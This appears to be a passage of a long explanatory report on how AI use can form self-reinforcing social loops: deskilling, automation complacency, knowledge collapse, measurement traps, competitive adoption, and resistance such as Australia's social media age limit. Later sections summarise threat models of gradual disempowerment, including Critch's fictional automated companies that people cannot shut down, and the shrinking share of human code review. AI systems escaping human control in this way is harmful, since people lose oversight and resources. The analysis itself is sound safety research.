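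In a related placement test, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised, which makes it unlikely that they had just become more efficient. Rismanchian and colleagues then analysed 6,698 supervised answers to randomly assigned questions and found that the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. This would lower a student's chance of answering correctly from 60 percent to about 53 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from a 2 to a 44 percent fall, and the researchers inferred AI use from the pattern without observing it.

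AI help does not always reduce skill. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners with an AI code generator wrote correct code 1.8 times as often as a comparison group while they had the tool, and did about as well as that group once they had lost it. A week later they did slightly, but not significantly, better. The tool's design may also matter. In a trial of about 1,000 high school students by Bastani and colleagues (2025), unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved performance in maths practice by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent, as Rismanchian and colleagues report. Liu and colleagues note that a tutor version, which guided students through the problems, partly prevented this harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking can reduce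 how much of it they hand over to AI.

There is decent evidence that help can reduce practice and that less practice can reduce learning, but these studies don't show whether lower skill then makes people rely on AI more, which would repeat the cycle. The Norwegian trial followed the same people for longest, but the researchers decided when the doctors used AI, so a doctor who had lost skill could not respond by using it more. The ALEKS data cover nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, but Rismanchian and colleagues analysed them by topic and quarter instead of tracking each student's use of AI and later skill. Study time could have kept falling because more students discovered chatbots or because the chatbots improved.

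### Why reliable systems get less scrutiny

Skilled people can also miss errors through automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely because it usually works. Decades of research, much of it in aviation, suggest that people are bad at monitoring a process they take no active part in.

This can get worse as a system gets better. Suppose a lawyer reviews 1,000 contracts drafted by AI. If 50 contain a serious error and she catches 80 percent of them, 10 get through. A better model makes only 20 errors, but she now reads less carefully and catches 40 percent, so 12 get through. In general, the number of errors that escape her is

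contracts × error rate × (1 − share of errors she catches),

so a lower error rate improves the result only if her own catch rate does not fall too far.

She has good reason to pay less attention. With the old model she found an error in one contract out of 25, and with the new one she finds an error in one out of 125. That makes the system look five times as reliable, although its true error rate has only fallen from 5 to 2 percent. She counts contracts as correct when she misses their errors. The less she checks, the more reliable the system seems, which creates a small self-reinforcing loop. Her firm could detect the problem by adding known errors to the contracts she reviews and counting how many she finds.

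If errors are rare and easy to fix later, a lawyer may do more good by checking less and spending the time on something else. Checking less is most dangerous when the remaining errors are concentrated in unusual cases, because she can learn little about how the system handles a strange contract from a long run of correct standard ones.

Complacency may also partly explain what happened in colonoscopy. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used detection software. A doctor used to waiting for the software's marker may search less thoroughly even when the software is off. This habit could disappear soon after doctors stop using the software, which would fit a decline during the period of AI use and no lasting loss afterwards. If this explanation is right, the doctors would still have known how to recognise a polyp.

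### A model of knowledge collapse

People who learn less may also produce less knowledge for others to use. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this could affect a whole community over many generations. The paper is purely theoretical and has not been peer reviewed. Acemoglu also co-wrote the separate model of AI updating speeds described earlier.

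In a hypothetical community of farmers, each farmer needs two kinds of knowledge to protect her crop: general knowledge, such as which pests are spreading and how they behave, and context-specific knowledge about her own field. Knowing her field is useless if she doesn't understand the pests. When she inspects her plants, she learns about her field and a little about the pests, and what she learns about the pests eventually reaches everyone. But her contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit her noticeably, so she considers only her own field when deciding how hard to work. Economists call this a learning externality because part of the value of her effort goes to other people and she ignores that part.

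The AI in the model gives each farmer advice about her field. It doesn't discover anything about pests or help spread what farmers know.

Let Xₜ be the precision of the community's general knowledge in generation t. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate, so a higher number means a smaller typical error.) The stock of general knowledge then follows

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λEₜ) + Σ²,

where Eₜ is the total effort of everyone who shares knowledge, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how quickly the world changes. Effort adds to the stock, and change makes old knowledge less useful. If X starts at 4, Σ² is 0.25 and nobody makes any effort, then 1/X rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75, so X falls to 2 and then to 1.33. Without new learning, it approaches zero.

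Each farmer chooses her effort, e, so that a little more would cost as much as it gained her:

e^(1/ε) = a × G(X) × g(Y), with Y = Y₀ + ae + τ.

Here Y is the precision of her knowledge of her own field. It combines what she knew already (Y₀), what she learns through effort (ae) and the AI's advice (τ). G(X) is the chance that an estimate with precision X is close enough to the truth to be useful, and g(Y) is how much a little more precision would raise that chance for her field. General knowledge encourages effort because it makes knowledge of the field more useful, while accurate AI discourages effort because it leaves her less to find out. The elasticity of effort, ε, measures how strongly her effort responds to changes in its return. If ε is 10, a 1 percent fall in the return reduces her effort by about 10 percent.

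To follow one community as its AI improves, take ε = 10, a = 5, Y₀ = 0.5, Σ² = 0.25 and λE = 1,000e. These numbers are invented, and a farmer's success is worth 1 and requires both kinds of knowledge. Solving the equations gives these long-run results:

| Chance that the AI's advice alone is close enough | Effort (no AI = 100) | General knowledge is good enough | Field knowledge is good enough | Benefit after the cost of effort | Tipping point for general knowledge |
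|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 95% | 75% | 0.59 | 8% |
| 52% | 50 | 95% | 77% | 0.67 | 21% |
| 68% | 10 | 93% | 79% | 0.73 | 48% |
| 73% | 2 | 87% | 81% | 0.70 | 70% |
| 74% | 0 | 0% | 81% | 0 | – |

At first, AI helps the farmers. They do half the work and make slightly better decisions, and general knowledge hardly suffers because they had more than enough of it. The benefit peaks when the AI's advice is good enough about 70 percent of the time. Beyond that point, better advice adds little to what farmers know about their fields, while the loss of general knowledge does more harm as it gets scarcer. Just above 73 percent, the community can no longer sustain any general knowledge. The farmers still know their fields better than they did without AI, but they can't do anything useful with what they know. This happens even though each farmer chose the level of effort that was best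 for her, given what everyone else did.

The last column shows a danger that arises before this threshold is reached. If a drought or a war pushed general knowledge below the tipping point, farmers would find effort less worthwhile, and general knowledge would keep falling until it vanished over the following generations, even if the AI got no better. Without AI, this would happen only if general knowledge were good enough less than 8 percent of the time. With AI advice that is good enough 73 percent of the time, it would happen if that figure fell below 70 percent for general knowledge.

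Such a collapse can happen only if effort is very elastic. As general knowledge (X) approaches zero, the effort needed to maintain it shrinks in proportion to X², while the effort people choose to make shrinks in proportion to X^(ε/2), where ε is the elasticity of effort. If ε is above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster, and the remaining knowledge disappears. If ε is below 4, people always make enough effort to rebuild a small stock, so knowledge never reaches zero at any finite level of AI accuracy. Even when ε is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the long-run stock, and under a mild technical condition, sufficiently accurate AI lowers welfare.

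In the model, effort and general knowledge form a self-reinforcing loop. AI affects this loop from outside, because its accuracy is fixed regardless of what people do. The model therefore supports only part of premise 2, because people's behaviour does not lead to the next advance in AI. It also differs from the cycle of falling skill, in which people rely on AI because they need it more, whereas in the model AI's advice becomes less useful to people as general knowledge erodes.

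### The proposed policies

Acemoglu and colleagues find that better sharing of human knowledge always raises general knowledge, increases the benefit to everyone and makes collapse less likely. But this protection is limited, because in large communities the AI accuracy that triggers collapse grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge. Doubling that number raises the threshold by only a fixed amount.

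Their more controversial proposal is to make AI advice less accurate by adding noise. A regulator would first suppress the advice completely until general knowledge recovered to a safe level, then allow it up to the accuracy that maximises long-run welfare. A community with plenty of general knowledge could skip the first phase, and one whose AI was still below that accuracy would need no cap. In the example, the regulator would cap the AI's accuracy at about 70 percent.

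Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reply that no developer wants to make its own product worse and that governments would struggle to agree on a limit or verify compliance. They think regulation within particular professions is more feasible, since several already restrict how their members give advice. A regulator would also need to know where the threshold lies. In the example, a cap set 4 percentage points too high would destroy the community's knowledge, so a regulator unsure of the threshold would have to set the cap well below the theoretical best. Improving knowledge sharing is the safer policy because it helps wherever the threshold is.

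### What survives the objections

Everyone in the model lives for one period and has the same incentives. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real communities contain older experts whose main activity is preserving and passing on knowledge. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose help with raising children may have shaped human evolution. These experts don't work for the private reward that AI takes away, so they would keep contributing after novices had stopped.

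An extension of the paper's model supports this objection. Acemoglu and colleagues add data that AI generates itself, a source of general knowledge that doesn't depend on human effort, and total collapse becomes impossible. Robbins points out that experts could play the same role. If such a source adds 0.1 to λE in every generation of the farming example, less than a thousandth of what the farmers contributed before AI, general knowledge is good enough 61 percent of the time in the worst case instead of never. The benefit then settles at 0.50, still below the 0.59 that the farmers had without AI.

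So Robbins's objection rules out a complete disappearance of knowledge, but not a lasting loss. Today's senior doctors learned by doing the routine cases that AI may take over. If trainees stop learning from those cases, there may also be fewer experts a generation later. Robbins proposes paying senior practitioners to audit AI systems and correct their mistakes, but this would help only while there are people qualified to do it.

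Kallel and El Louadi focus on the elasticity of effort, meaning how much people's effort to learn responds to each improvement in AI. Whether collapse is possible depends on this elasticity, but the paper does not estimate it and nobody has measured it. Doctors and engineers keep learning partly because of licences, liability and professional pride, so their effort may be quite inelastic. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model, likewise gives professions with mandatory training as a case in which AI would erode collective knowledge without eliminating it. An elasticity above 4 seems more plausible for tasks where people learn only to get an answer and nobody checks whether they understood it. The trials of unaided skill do not settle this, because they measured performance and not elasticity.

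Kallel and El Louadi also argue that AI can produce general knowledge, citing the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted. This is a serious problem for the basic model but less of one for its extensions. If AI supplies a fixed amount of new knowledge, more accurate personal advice still lowers the total. If AI also gets better at pooling what people learn, general knowledge still erodes unless pooling improves fast enough. But the extensions do not cover a system whose own discoveries increase along with the accuracy of its advice. General knowledge could then grow even as people learned less, although people might no longer understand it.

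The most direct evidence about shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), as cited by Kallel and El Louadi, found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, since a programmer who solves a problem in a private chat leaves nothing for the next person to find. But the programmers may have moved their discussions to places researchers can't see, such as company wikis. AI developers may also learn from the private chats, in which case the knowledge would still exist but belong to a few companies.

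A fall in public contributions is only the first stage in the model. The community would then collectively know less, and after that people would make worse decisions even though they still received accurate advice. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that nobody has documented a society-wide collapse. They propose comparing workplaces that adopt AI at different times and measuring how much people contribute to shared documentation and public discussion. Researchers would also have to check what people do with the time they save. If programmers spent it on harder problems and published the solutions, AI could increase general knowledge while reducing the effort spent on each routine question.

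## How measurement and competition push people to optimise

Whether programmers spend the time AI saves them on harder problems depends partly on what their employer measures. A programmer who has to close a certain number of tasks each week will probably use the time to close more tasks. She is using AI to optimise for a target herself, rather than being steered by a recommender. Job applicants do the same when they tailor their CVs to a match score.

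Measures and competition can both draw people into this kind of optimisation. Someone who recognises that a measure is misleading can sometimes ignore it, but competition may keep people optimising even when they fully understand what is happening.

### What can go wrong with a measure

A school that wants its students to write well might buy AI software to score their essays for structure, grammar and vocabulary. If students find that long sentences and rare words raise their scores, they may use more of both, and the scores will go up without the essays getting better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The students and teachers may still want good writing, but they can no longer use the scores to judge it.

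Value capture changes what people want. One student used to write because it helped her work out what she thought. After a year with the software, she checks her score before she rereads the essay, and a high score pleases her even if the essay bored her. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) explains Nguyen's worry that a metric may match what people value now but stop their values from developing, because people who work towards a number may no longer ask what they care about.

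In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described another possibility, reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the available means. The software cannot score poems or spoken debates, so the school gradually drops both, and its teachers come to think of good writing as a well-organised essay. The school has narrowed the aim it bought the software to serve. This can happen even if the scores are accurate and no student cares about them.

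More accurate software would help against Goodhart's law, because students could then raise their scores only by writing better. But it might make value capture worse, since an accurate score is easier to mistake for the thing it measures. It also would not bring back the poems. The three problems affect agency differently. Value capture threatens the student's authorship of her own desires, while reverse adaptation removes an option that some students would have valued. Goodhart's law by itself mainly deprives the school of information.

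Optimising for a measure can look successful for a long time before anyone notices the damage. Schmer-Galunder retells political scientist James Scott's account of eighteenth-century German foresters who planted timber trees at exact intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and their method became the world standard for the next century. But the soil degraded without leaf litter and varied plants, and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease. This damage became visible only after several generations. Schmer-Galunder argues that AI makes value capture much faster and more widespread. That may be right, but the article is conceptual and does not measure how often value capture happens, with or without AI.

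### How people behave when AI assesses them

People can also optimise for a target they have only imagined. In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect to be assessed by AI rather than by a human.

In one experiment, 1,138 people took part in two sessions at least four days apart and rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first session, people who had heard nothing about an assessment averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI assessor averaged 5.85. Expecting a human assessor raised people's self-ratings, and expecting AI raised them more than twice as much.

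These differences could affect who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 percent of the participants would qualify under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Raising the threshold would restore the original selection only if everyone had adjusted their answers by the same amount.

Much of this evidence comes from people who were imagining an application, but Goergen and colleagues also tested situations with real consequences. They asked 1,789 people to rank four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them, and used the rankings to decide who could join a research pool. People again ranked the analytical attributes higher for an algorithmic assessor than for a human one, though the effect was small. The researchers also advertised two otherwise identical jobs on the freelancing site Upwork. The 278 applicants rated themselves,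 on average, 4.41 out of 7 for being analytical when the advert mentioned AI assessment and 4.02 when it mentioned a human recruiter. The researchers could not guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned to the two adverts.

People seem to present themselves as more analytical to AI because they believe AI assessment favours analytical traits. When participants first wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, they presented themselves about as they did to a human. When they instead wrote down why an algorithm might be able to consider emotions and intuition, they presented themselves as less analytical than they did to a human. Telling people that a human would make the final decision after AI had handled the first stages weakened the effect but did not remove it.

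This is good evidence that AI assessment can make self-descriptions less reliable, as Goodhart's law would predict, but it is not evidence of value capture. People who were assessed by AI in one session and by a human in the other changed their answers to suit the assessor, averaging 6.00 for AI and 5.52 for the human. This looks more like tactics than a change in what they valued.

Goergen and colleagues also tested only people's side of the loop. If employers trained their next screening system on successful applicants who had all played up their analytical side, the system might learn to prefer such applicants. The applicants' belief that AI favours analytical people would then become true.

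### When seeing the problem does not help

Reflecting for a few minutes on what an algorithm might value changed what those participants did. Reflection is less useful to people whose best choice depends on what others do.

Imagine two architects who compete for the same clients. Each can pitch one careful design or use AI to pitch ten. The invented payoffs below stand for everything an architect cares about, including income and free time:

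| | Her rival holds out | Her rival adopts AI |
|---|---|---|
| She holds out | 3 | 1 |
| She adopts AI | 4 | 2 |

If the architect's rival doesn't adopt AI, she gains clients by adopting it, and her payoff rises from 3 to 4. If her rival does adopt it, adopting it too raises her payoff from 1 to 2. She does better by adopting AI whatever her rival does, and the same is true for her rival. Both therefore adopt it and get 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both architects may understand it perfectly, but neither can escape it by acting alone.

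Now suppose a better AI model comes out. An architect who adopts it alone gets 5 instead of 4, and one who holds out alone gets 0 instead of 1. If both adopt it, each still gets 2, because their advantages cancel out. Neither is better off than before, but an architect who holds out while the other adopts now gets 2 less than they would by adopting too, instead of 1 less.

The greater disadvantage of holding out can draw in people who previously had good reason not to adopt. Suppose both architects love designing by hand enough that holding out is worth an extra 1.5 to each. With the old model, each gets 4.5 if both hold out, and neither wants to switch because adopting alone would bring only 4. With the new model, adopting alone brings 5, while holding out against an adopter brings only 1.5. Both now adopt, and each ends up with 2. Nobody has misled them and they still love designing by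 hand, but neither can realistically keep doing so.

An advance in AI could also leave both architects better off. If the software helped them design better buildings that clients paid more for, the payoff when both adopt might rise from 2 to 3.5. For architects who don't particularly love designing by hand, this is more than the 3 they would get if neither adopted, so they are not trapped, even though each still has to adopt to keep up. Those who love designing by hand would still be trapped, because they would be worse off than before, when they had 4.5.

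So competitive pressure alone does not show that people are in a trap. To show that, researchers need evidence that a person would lose by stopping alone but would gain if everyone stopped. Premise 2 needs further evidence, because it implies that the loss from stopping alone grows as AI improves.

### Paying to get rid of TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, made both comparisons for American college students who use TikTok or Instagram. In summer 2023, they asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. They then asked how much the students would need if the researchers also offered other participants at their university money to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much the students would value having all participants' accounts deactivated,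 including their own.

The method gave students a reason to answer honestly. A computer chose the payment for deactivating, and a selected student would receive it only if it was higher than the minimum that the student had named. Naming a higher minimum could not raise the payment, but it could cost the student a worthwhile deal. The researchers told students that they would run the campus-wide version if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university. Bursztyn and colleagues report these averages for active users:

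| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others also get an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

A TikTok user who quits alone is like an architect who holds out against an adopter, and loses $55 on average. But the average user would also pay $24 to remove the app from campus for a month, just as the architects would prefer 3 to 2. The difference between a $55 loss and a $24 gain is $79, which is an estimate of how much it hurts to be left out. When asked why they still used their platform, users who wanted a world without it most often cited fear of missing out.

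Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps to check whether students were just expressing a dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone habits. People who quit navigation apps have less reason to feel left out than people who quit social media. On average, students wanted to keep the navigation apps even when the alternative was for everyone to give them up. This suggests that the results for TikTok and Instagram reflect something particular to social media.

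The evidence for a trap is strong for many of these students but weaker for users in general. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. But the experiment may understate how much users would gain if everyone quit, because the proposed deactivation would have left many of a student's friends online.

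The study measured the trap only once, so it cannot show whether better recommenders deepen it. It does suggest how companies could. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can increase demand for a product by making life worse for people who don't have it. On iPhones, for example, messages from Android phones appear in green bubbles instead of blue ones, which marks out their senders. In the architects' game, this would be like lowering the payoff for holding out from 1 to 0 without raising the payoff for adopting. People who never joined can be worse off too. *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that the average amount students would pay to remove TikTok from campus rises from $24 to $43 when non-users are included.

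### A company that set out to double its output

Employers can create similar pressure by setting a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests (proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review before they take effect) merged per engineer each month. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

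The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of this rise, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, while the change at the date of the announcement was small.

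The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two alternative methods gave estimates of only 14 to 18 percent for the average effect of adoption, and neither estimate was clearly distinguishable from zero. These methods may, however, understate an effect that grows over time.

Developers are unlikely to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, the kind of behaviour Goodhart's law describes. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, AI can write more lines than a task needs, and He and colleagues did not measure how useful the added code was.

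The measure also left out changes in code review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviews grew from 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but the reversal rate would not reveal code that is merely hard to maintain.

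This is some of the better evidence for premise 2, because one use of AI created a need for another. Developers wrote more code with AI than their colleagues could check, so the company started using AI for checking too. Monthly spending on the coding tool Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and such revenue helps AI companies pay for the next model. However, the company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on it, so few other companies may have changed as much.

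It is unclear whether the developers were in a trap, because He and colleagues did not measure their satisfaction or ask whether they would rather everyone went back to working without AI. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent, which suggests a downside, but developers may also have enjoyed getting more done. The study also did not measure the consequences of not adopting the tools at this company, where 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis never did. He and colleagues mention that another company, the cryptocurrency firm Coinbase, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

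### Do measurable goals win?

In a 2019 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI could shift power across society towards goals that are easy to measure. Developers train AI by trial and error, which works best when they can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to make people safer, and reports could fall because victims no longer expect the police to help. Organisations that pursue measurable goals would therefore benefit more from AI, outcompete the others and control a growing share of resources.

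In an invented example, two groups of companies start with equal resources. Those with measurable goals grow by 10 percent a year, while those whose goals are harder to measure grow by 5 percent. After 20 years, the companies with measurable goals hold 72 percent of the total. If AI raises their growth to 15 percent and does nothing for the others, they hold 86 percent after the same period. Measurable goals end up with more resources behind them even though every company keeps its original goals, so no value capture has occurred. AI can cause this shift without making competition fiercer, as long as it widens the advantage of having a measurable goal.

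Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that competition often rewards real success instead of good numbers. A company that maximises this year's revenue may go bankrupt, while one that looks after its customers survives. He thought measurable goals have a clear advantage only where an organisation's success depends on people who look only at the numbers. He doubted that even politicians face much pressure of this kind, since they ignore most of economists' advice on raising GDP. He also argued that AI should help people steer society towards many different aims, so Christiano needed to show that the harm would outweigh this benefit. He added that someone could have written a similar warning a few centuries ago about machines stronger than humans.

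Christiano agreed that firms, governments and people pursue a mix of aims and that AI would improve people's ability to steer. But he argued that long-term profit and survival are also easy to measure, so Ngo's successful company is still pursuing a measurable goal. He added that automated reasoning, unlike physical strength, may serve some long-term goals much better than others. People could then gain a great deal from AI and still have less influence over the future compared with automated systems. Christiano was describing what might happen if researchers failed to learn how to train AI for aims that are hard to measure, though he thought they would probably succeed.

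Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly neglecting an unmeasured aim leads to a measurable loss. If thin code review soon causes failures that drive customers away, companies have a reason to make reviews thorough again, as Ngo would expect. If the failures take ten years to appear, careful companies may have gone out of business by then. The German foresters' losses were also slow to appear. The software company's experience cannot resolve the disagreement, because He and colleagues followed only that firm for a little over two years and did not compare its fortunes with those of more careful rivals.

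### Processes that continue whoever takes part

If competition rewards automation, persuading one company to hold back may achieve little, because another can take its place. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it tends to continue whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front.

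Critch notes that it is sometimes easier to persuade a whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave. Similarly, the TikTok study found that the average user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid for everyone to quit together.

Critch applies the idea to a fictional "production web", a story closely related to gradual disempowerment. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, and people come to depend on them so heavily that nobody can shut them down. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need to survive. Two other versions of the story end the same way. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In the other, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules either relax them or lose economic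 importance.

Critch chose what happens in his stories, so they illustrate a robust process but are not evidence that one exists. They assume that every company or country that holds back will lose out, but Critch himself cites policy research on industries in which competition raised safety standards.

Critch's account is most useful for explaining why such a process would be hard to stop. Competition acts as a control loop, like a thermostat. When a company automates too slowly, it loses business until it either catches up or closes. Giving each company and AI system better aims may therefore not be enough, and Critch thinks people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure. For example, the architects who loved designing by hand shared good aims, yet both adopted AI once holding out became too costly.

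The software company is a small real example of a process surviving a change of participants. Its developers began with the coding tool Cursor, which the company retired in February 2026 after most of them had moved to Claude Code, and output kept rising. But an executive had set the target and could withdraw it. If he did, and developers went on producing more because rival companies were doing so, the pressure would be coming from competition, as Critch predicts. If they slowed down, the process would have depended on his decision.

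## What slows or reverses the loops

The executive who told the software company's engineers to double their output could also have withdrawn the target. Premise 3 is that such decisions, together with the responses of voters, courts and regulators, are too weak to stop the loops. It would be false only if people's resistance brought the net loop gain below 1 before too much had changed.

### What accounts of gradual catastrophe leave out

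In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual AI catastrophe include feedback that worsens the risk but omit feedback that would resist it. He concentrates on two papers from 2025. Kasirzadeh describes how smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption could accumulate until society collapses. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, which they trace through the economy, culture and the state. Jedlička objects that both papers portray the public as mostly passive. He makes a similar complaint about Krook, who imagines people handing their decisions to AI without ever challenging it.

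Jedlička criticises technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He names several social mechanisms that could redirect the spread of AI. Most could either lower or raise loop gain, though he doesn't discuss them in those terms.

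How people interpret a technology can slow or reverse a loop, because they respond to what they believe it is doing. In the same way, customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if bad management was the real cause, which would lower the loop's gain. But job applicants who believe all their rivals use AI will use it too, which raises the gain whether or not they are right.

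Mobilisation turns shared beliefs into organised action. Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, who were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The direct effects were often short-lived. His recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and the American screenwriters' campaign for rules on AI. He thinks today's displaced workers may organise more effectively because many are highly skilled.

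However, mobilisation against AI can provoke countermobilisation. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and businesses depend on AI's continued growth, and who have the money and political power to defend it. This bloc would raise the loops' gain, counteracting resistance to AI. It would also grow as AI spread, so countermobilisation could become part of a self-reinforcing loop.

Early institutional decisions also matter because they can be hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and the choice lasted. Similarly, an early limit on AI could keep the gain low for decades, while early dependence could keep it high. Jedlička contrasts the European Union's stricter AI laws and worker protections with the Chinese Communist Party's tight control over deployment and the largely voluntary approach of the United States. The same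 loop could therefore level off in one country and keep growing in another. But governments that fear falling behind a rival may promote AI more aggressively, which would raise the gain in both countries.

The last two mechanisms are psychological. Attachment raises the gain because people who have bonded with an AI system have a reason to keep using and defending it. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds with robots in their homes within days, although the robots could not speak. Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. It would lower the gain if people came to see AI as an overbearing guardian. But a teenager whose government closes her social media account may direct the same urge against the ban.

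These reactions could start before very powerful AI exists. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of such AI alone changes society enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern it. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out false because it alarmed people into acting, so the warnings of writers who believe premise 3 also counteract the loops.

The critique shows that premise 3 needs evidence of its own, but it doesn't show that resistance will succeed. Jedlička does not estimate the strength of any mechanism, and he uses history only for illustration. He grants that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He also warns that earlier societies' escapes from technological traps don't guarantee that humanity will escape this one.

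### Australia's age limit for social media

Limits on children's use of social media offer a chance to measure such resistance. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as TikTok and Instagram to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so face fines, but children and parents do not.

*Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, compares surveys of children aged 10 to 15 and their parents taken around the time the law took effect with surveys taken about three months later. The figure for children's use with or without an account comes from Xinhua's report on the evaluation, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

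| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who agree that most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who agree that kids without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
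| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Australia's social media ban for under-16s clearly changed what companies did. According to Social Media Today, platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Children's behaviour changed much less. Half of those who kept an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said it had guessed their age wrongly, so many did not have to evade anything. Some activity also moved elsewhere, as children used messaging apps and online games more often and the share using Pinterest rose from 17 to 22 percent. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, so there is no clear sign that the ban pushed them from feeds to chatbots.

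An independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), found even less effect. It followed 408 adolescents and found no clear difference in social media use between those just under 16 and those just over. More than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

That comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect a drop in daily use from 90 to 45 percent. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds while rising from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16, which hints at a smaller effect. The comparison would also miss anything that affected both groups, such as a 16-year-old posting less because her younger friends had left.

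The change in norms may matter more than the small fall in use. Many of the American students who wanted a world without TikTok kept using it for fear of missing out. If Australian children think fewer of their friends are online, they miss less by leaving, and each child who leaves makes it easier for the next, so the loop would run in reverse. But children's beliefs about how many others use social media fell by 11 percentage points while use itself fell by only 4, so the old norm may return once they notice that most of their friends are still online. The regulator plans further surveys up to two years after the ban began.

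The government has responded to the weak results by strengthening the law. Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026) reports that the government has doubled the maximum fine and that 82 percent of Australian adults support the limits. Support was only slightly weaker among adults who use social media every day (79 percent) than among those who use it less often (90 percent), although these adults were endorsing limits on children, not on themselves.

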